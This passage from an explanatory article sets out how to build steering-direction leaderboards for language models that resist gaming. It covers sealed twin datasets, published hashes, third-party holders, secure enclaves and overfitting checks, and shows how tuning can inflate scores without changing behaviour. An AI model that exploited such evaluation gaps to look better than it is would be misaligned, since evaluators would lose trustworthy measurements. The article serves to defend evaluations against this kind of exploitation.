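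They would therefore also keep the types of task secret. The exam would work as follows:

1. The organisers publish the rules, limits and scoring policy.
2. A small committee collects the tasks and publishes a hash of the encrypted files, so that nobody can change them later without detection.
3. Developers submit their final models before seeing any tasks.
4. The organisers run all models with the same software. If they find a scoring error, they disclose it and rerun every model.
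5. They publish the results, and then the tasks and code within two to four weeks.

A ranking of models by steering directions could copy the secret task types by announcing 15 possible behaviours and choosing which to measure after developers submit their models. A game like Steering Arena can't do this, because players need to know which behaviour to aim for. It can still publish a hash of its sealed twin at the start of the season. The hash would show that the operator didn't replace the twin after seeing the entries, but not that the operator kept it secret.

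Cruz and Aji acknowledge that nobody has run such an exam yet. It would need trusted organisers and people willing to write good tasks for an unproven event. Cruz and Aji suggest starting with 5 to 10 tasks, so the ranking could depend heavily on which tasks the committee chooses.

Smaller contests already use delayed release. In ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview Agent Competition* (2025), participants spent three weeks building programs to play three public games. The organisers decided the final ranking on private games, which they planned to make public afterwards. Prize winners had to publish their methods as open source. The organisers chose which programs to test on the private games partly by their public scores, so a program overfitted to the public games could take the place of a better one. On a steering leaderboard, the operator can test every entry because scoring the sealed twin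 takes little compute.

The main drawback of delayed release is that mistakes affect the ranking before outsiders can find them. Cruz and Aji cite a corrected version of the GSM8k mathematics benchmark. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the 405-billion-parameter Llama made the same number of errors on the original, but Llama made eight times as many as Claude on the corrected version. An operator who uses sealed pairs should therefore have someone outside the project review them before the season starts.

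### A third party and secure hardware

If the operator also competes, or depends on money from competitors, someone else should hold the test. For AILuminate, MLCommons (2025) states that none of the models' developers had advance knowledge of the prompts or access to the evaluator. Outsiders cannot verify this, and testing a closed model still sends the prompts to the developer's server.

A secure enclave can reduce the second problem. It is a protected part of a computer whose contents even the computer's owner can't normally read. *Attestable Audits* (2025) applies enclaves to safety benchmarks. The chip measures the software it loads and signs the result with a key that nobody can extract, so a remote user can check which software is running. However, researchers have found several ways to attack such hardware.

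In August 2026, Google DeepMind used enclaves to let others test a closed model. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) reports that the evaluators couldn't see the model's weights and Google couldn't see their prompts. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The auditing institute AVERI tested it with unreleased prompts from MLCommons, and the Singapore AI Safety Institute used its own.

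Both accounts come from participants, and the enclaves ran in Google's own cloud. But the pilot went further than the earlier test in OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, in which Anthropic supplied an open-source model as a stand-in for its own.

An enclave could also let an evaluator run an extraction recipe on a closed model and receive only the score. The developer would have to approve code that reads the model's activations and be sure that the returned numbers reveal little about the weights. Until someone has tested this, an operator who wants to include closed models should plan to score those models' answers.

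### Four checks, in order

The operator should choose the checks and their pass thresholds before the season starts. At the end of the season, it should check the leading entries and some from the middle of the ranking. The middle entries show how much scores change when nobody has optimised for the top position.

The operator can check for overfitting by scoring the entries on new prompts along the same direction. Suppose the leading text scores 0.10 on 16 public prompts. In the earlier example, luck raised the winner's score by as much as 0.018 on average, so it could explain a fall to 0.09 on 64 new prompts. A fall to 0.03 suggests that the text depends on the wording of the public prompts. But if texts from the middle of the ranking lose a similar share of their scores, the new prompts may produce lower scores for any text.

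The operator runs the same recipe on the sealed pairs to get a new direction, then scores the entries along it using the fresh prompts. An entry fails this check if its score on the fresh prompts holds along the original direction but falls much further than usual along the new one. The operator should also compare the rankings from the two directions, because the order of entries can change a lot even when the average score is similar.

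For a contest between texts, the operator checks for overfitting by deriving the direction in another open-weight model and scoring the texts there, with neutral texts as the zero point. An entry fails if it has no effect relative to the neutral texts or moves the model's state in the opposite direction, as many of Steering Arena's pro-human entries did in Llama. A failed entry may still have a real effect in the original model, but the claim must be limited to that model. On a leaderboard that scores answers, the operator instead changes the model that reads them. Where models compete on their own activations, the operator skips this check.

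**Blind ratings of behaviour.** Raters discard broken text, then compare the model's output with and without the entry, or before and after tuning, without knowing which is which. An entry fails if raters prefer its output only about half the time. If the true preference rate is 65%, the operator needs about 85 comparisons, not counting those with no clear preference, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The operator should also include an entry optimised for a random direction as a control, which Steering Arena's study lacked.

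The first three checks mostly require computing time, and each isolates one cause of overfitting. Blind ratings come last because they take people's time. But an operator who can run only one check should choose the ratings, because only they measure behaviour.

### A worked case with a sealed twin

Suppose a leaderboard has 400 seed pairs. The operator publishes a random half and seals the other, making sure each half has the same number of pairs from each value axis. A developer then tunes a model using the public pairs. The operator runs the recipe on each half in both the original and tuned models, and measures the average cosine on fresh prompts.

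| | Before tuning | After tuning | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public direction | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Sealed direction | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.02 |

The share of the gain that did not carry over is

(0.08 − 0.02) / 0.08 = 0.75

or three quarters.

To judge whether this is unusual, the operator needs to compare it with results from models that nobody tuned to the public pairs. Successive versions of models from before publication are suitable because ordinary training also changes directions and readings. Suppose that across 12 such updates, the gain on the public direction minus the gain on the sealed one has an average of zero and a standard deviation of 0.01. The tuned model's gap of 0.06 is then six standard deviations above the average. If the standard deviation were 0.05, the same gap would not be unusual.

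The percentage alone can mislead when gains are small. A model that gains 0.008 on the public direction and 0.002 on the sealed one has also lost three quarters of its gain, but its gap of 0.006 is well within the normal range. The operator should therefore publish both gains and the normal range of gaps. Before publishing any of the 400 pairs, the operator can also split them at random many times to see how much the gap varies.

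If the two halves give nearly the same vector, moving the activations along the public vector can't by itself produce a large gap. When the activation differences of any two pairs have an average cosine of 0.1, the earlier formula gives a cosine of 0.96 between directions from two sets of 200. A shift that adds 0.08 along one direction then adds about 0.077 along the other, so a gain of only 0.02 suggests a more specific cause. For example, training on the public texts may have changed how the model represents them, so that the recipe now finds a different public direction. The operator can test this by comparing the cosine between the public and sealed directions before and after tuning.

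This also means a sealed twin is a weak test of whether someone has exploited the direction itself. If the two halves give almost the same vector, an entry that exploits the published vector will also exploit the sealed one.

A sealed twin also can't reveal flaws that both halves of the data share. Suppose the kinder response is longer in 80% of the 400 pairs. A random split will leave that share at about 80% in each half, so both directions will partly measure length. A developer who strengthens the model's internal signal for length could then gain 0.08 on both directions without making the model kinder, and the operator would conclude that the whole gain carried over to the sealed direction. If Steering Arena had sealed half of its seed pairs, that half would probably have contained the same contrast between action and inaction as the public half.

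The operator needs a second sealed set to find shared flaws, written by different authors who work only from a definition of the behaviour. They should match the two responses in each pair for length, activity and other known confounds. Their idea of kindness may differ from the original authors' idea, so the normal gap will be larger and the operator has to measure it again with untuned models.

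Sealing half the pairs makes the direction only slightly less precise if the pair differences are similar enough. When the average cosine between pair differences is 0.1, going from 400 pairs to 200 lowers the expected cosine between directions from separate samples of that size from 0.98 to 0.96. When the average is only 0.01, the expected cosine falls from 0.80 to 0.67, and the operator should write more pairs before splitting them.

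### Choices for three kinds of leaderboard

For a research game on an open-weight model, the operator should publish the model version, direction, recipe, public seed pairs, test prompts, scorer and entries from the start. Competitors could work out a hidden direction from exact scores anyway, and much of the research value comes from seeing how they exploit a known one. The operator should also seal half the seed pairs and a larger set of prompts, and publish a hash of the encrypted files.

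During the season, the public score can update after every submission. The final ranking should use the sealed pairs and prompts, so that overfitting to the public files doesn't improve an entry's final rank. The operator then runs the other checks on the leading entries, publishes the sealed files and starts the next season with new ones. Entries that fail should stay on the board with a note of which check they failed, because failed exploits are also worth reporting.

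For a ranking of open-weight models, the operator should publish the recipe, the scorer, half the seed pairs and a set of practice prompts. The official score should come from the sealed half of the seed pairs and a set of hidden prompts. The operator can run every model locally, so neither is sent to a developer's server. Developers should submit fixed weights before official scoring begins and receive one official score per season. Otherwise, they can try many versions and keep the one that scores best by chance.

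The published ranking should show the public and sealed scores side by side, along with the normal gap between the two for untuned models. The score should not depend on the scale of the activations. The operator should withhold results for each value axis and prompt until the end of the season. Once the operator releases the sealed files, anyone with enough computing power can recompute the whole ranking. Models at the top also need blind ratings of their answers.

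If a ranking includes closed models, all models should answer the same prompts, and an open-weight reading model should score the answers. A third party that doesn't develop competing models should write the prompts, hold the sealed pairs and run the test. It can publish the reading model, the recipe and a practice direction in advance, but should keep the official direction secret until the round ends.

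Until the round ends, the third party should report only broad grades. Developers know their own answers and can run the reading model, so exact scores would help them work out the official direction. After the round, the third party should publish the prompts, answers, sealed pairs and exact scores so that outsiders can recompute the readings, even for closed models.

Each round needs new prompts, because the companies' servers have received the old ones. If a company agrees to use an enclave, the third party could keep its prompts for longer. The ranking should list open-weight and closed models separately, as in *LLM Olympiad*, because nobody outside the company can confirm which model or additional software produced a closed system's answers. Repeating a few prompts during the test can reveal only some changes.

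Blind ratings matter most in this case because developers can use the public reading model to select their answers. The operator should describe the result as a ranking of what the models write, not as a measurement of a closed model's internal values.
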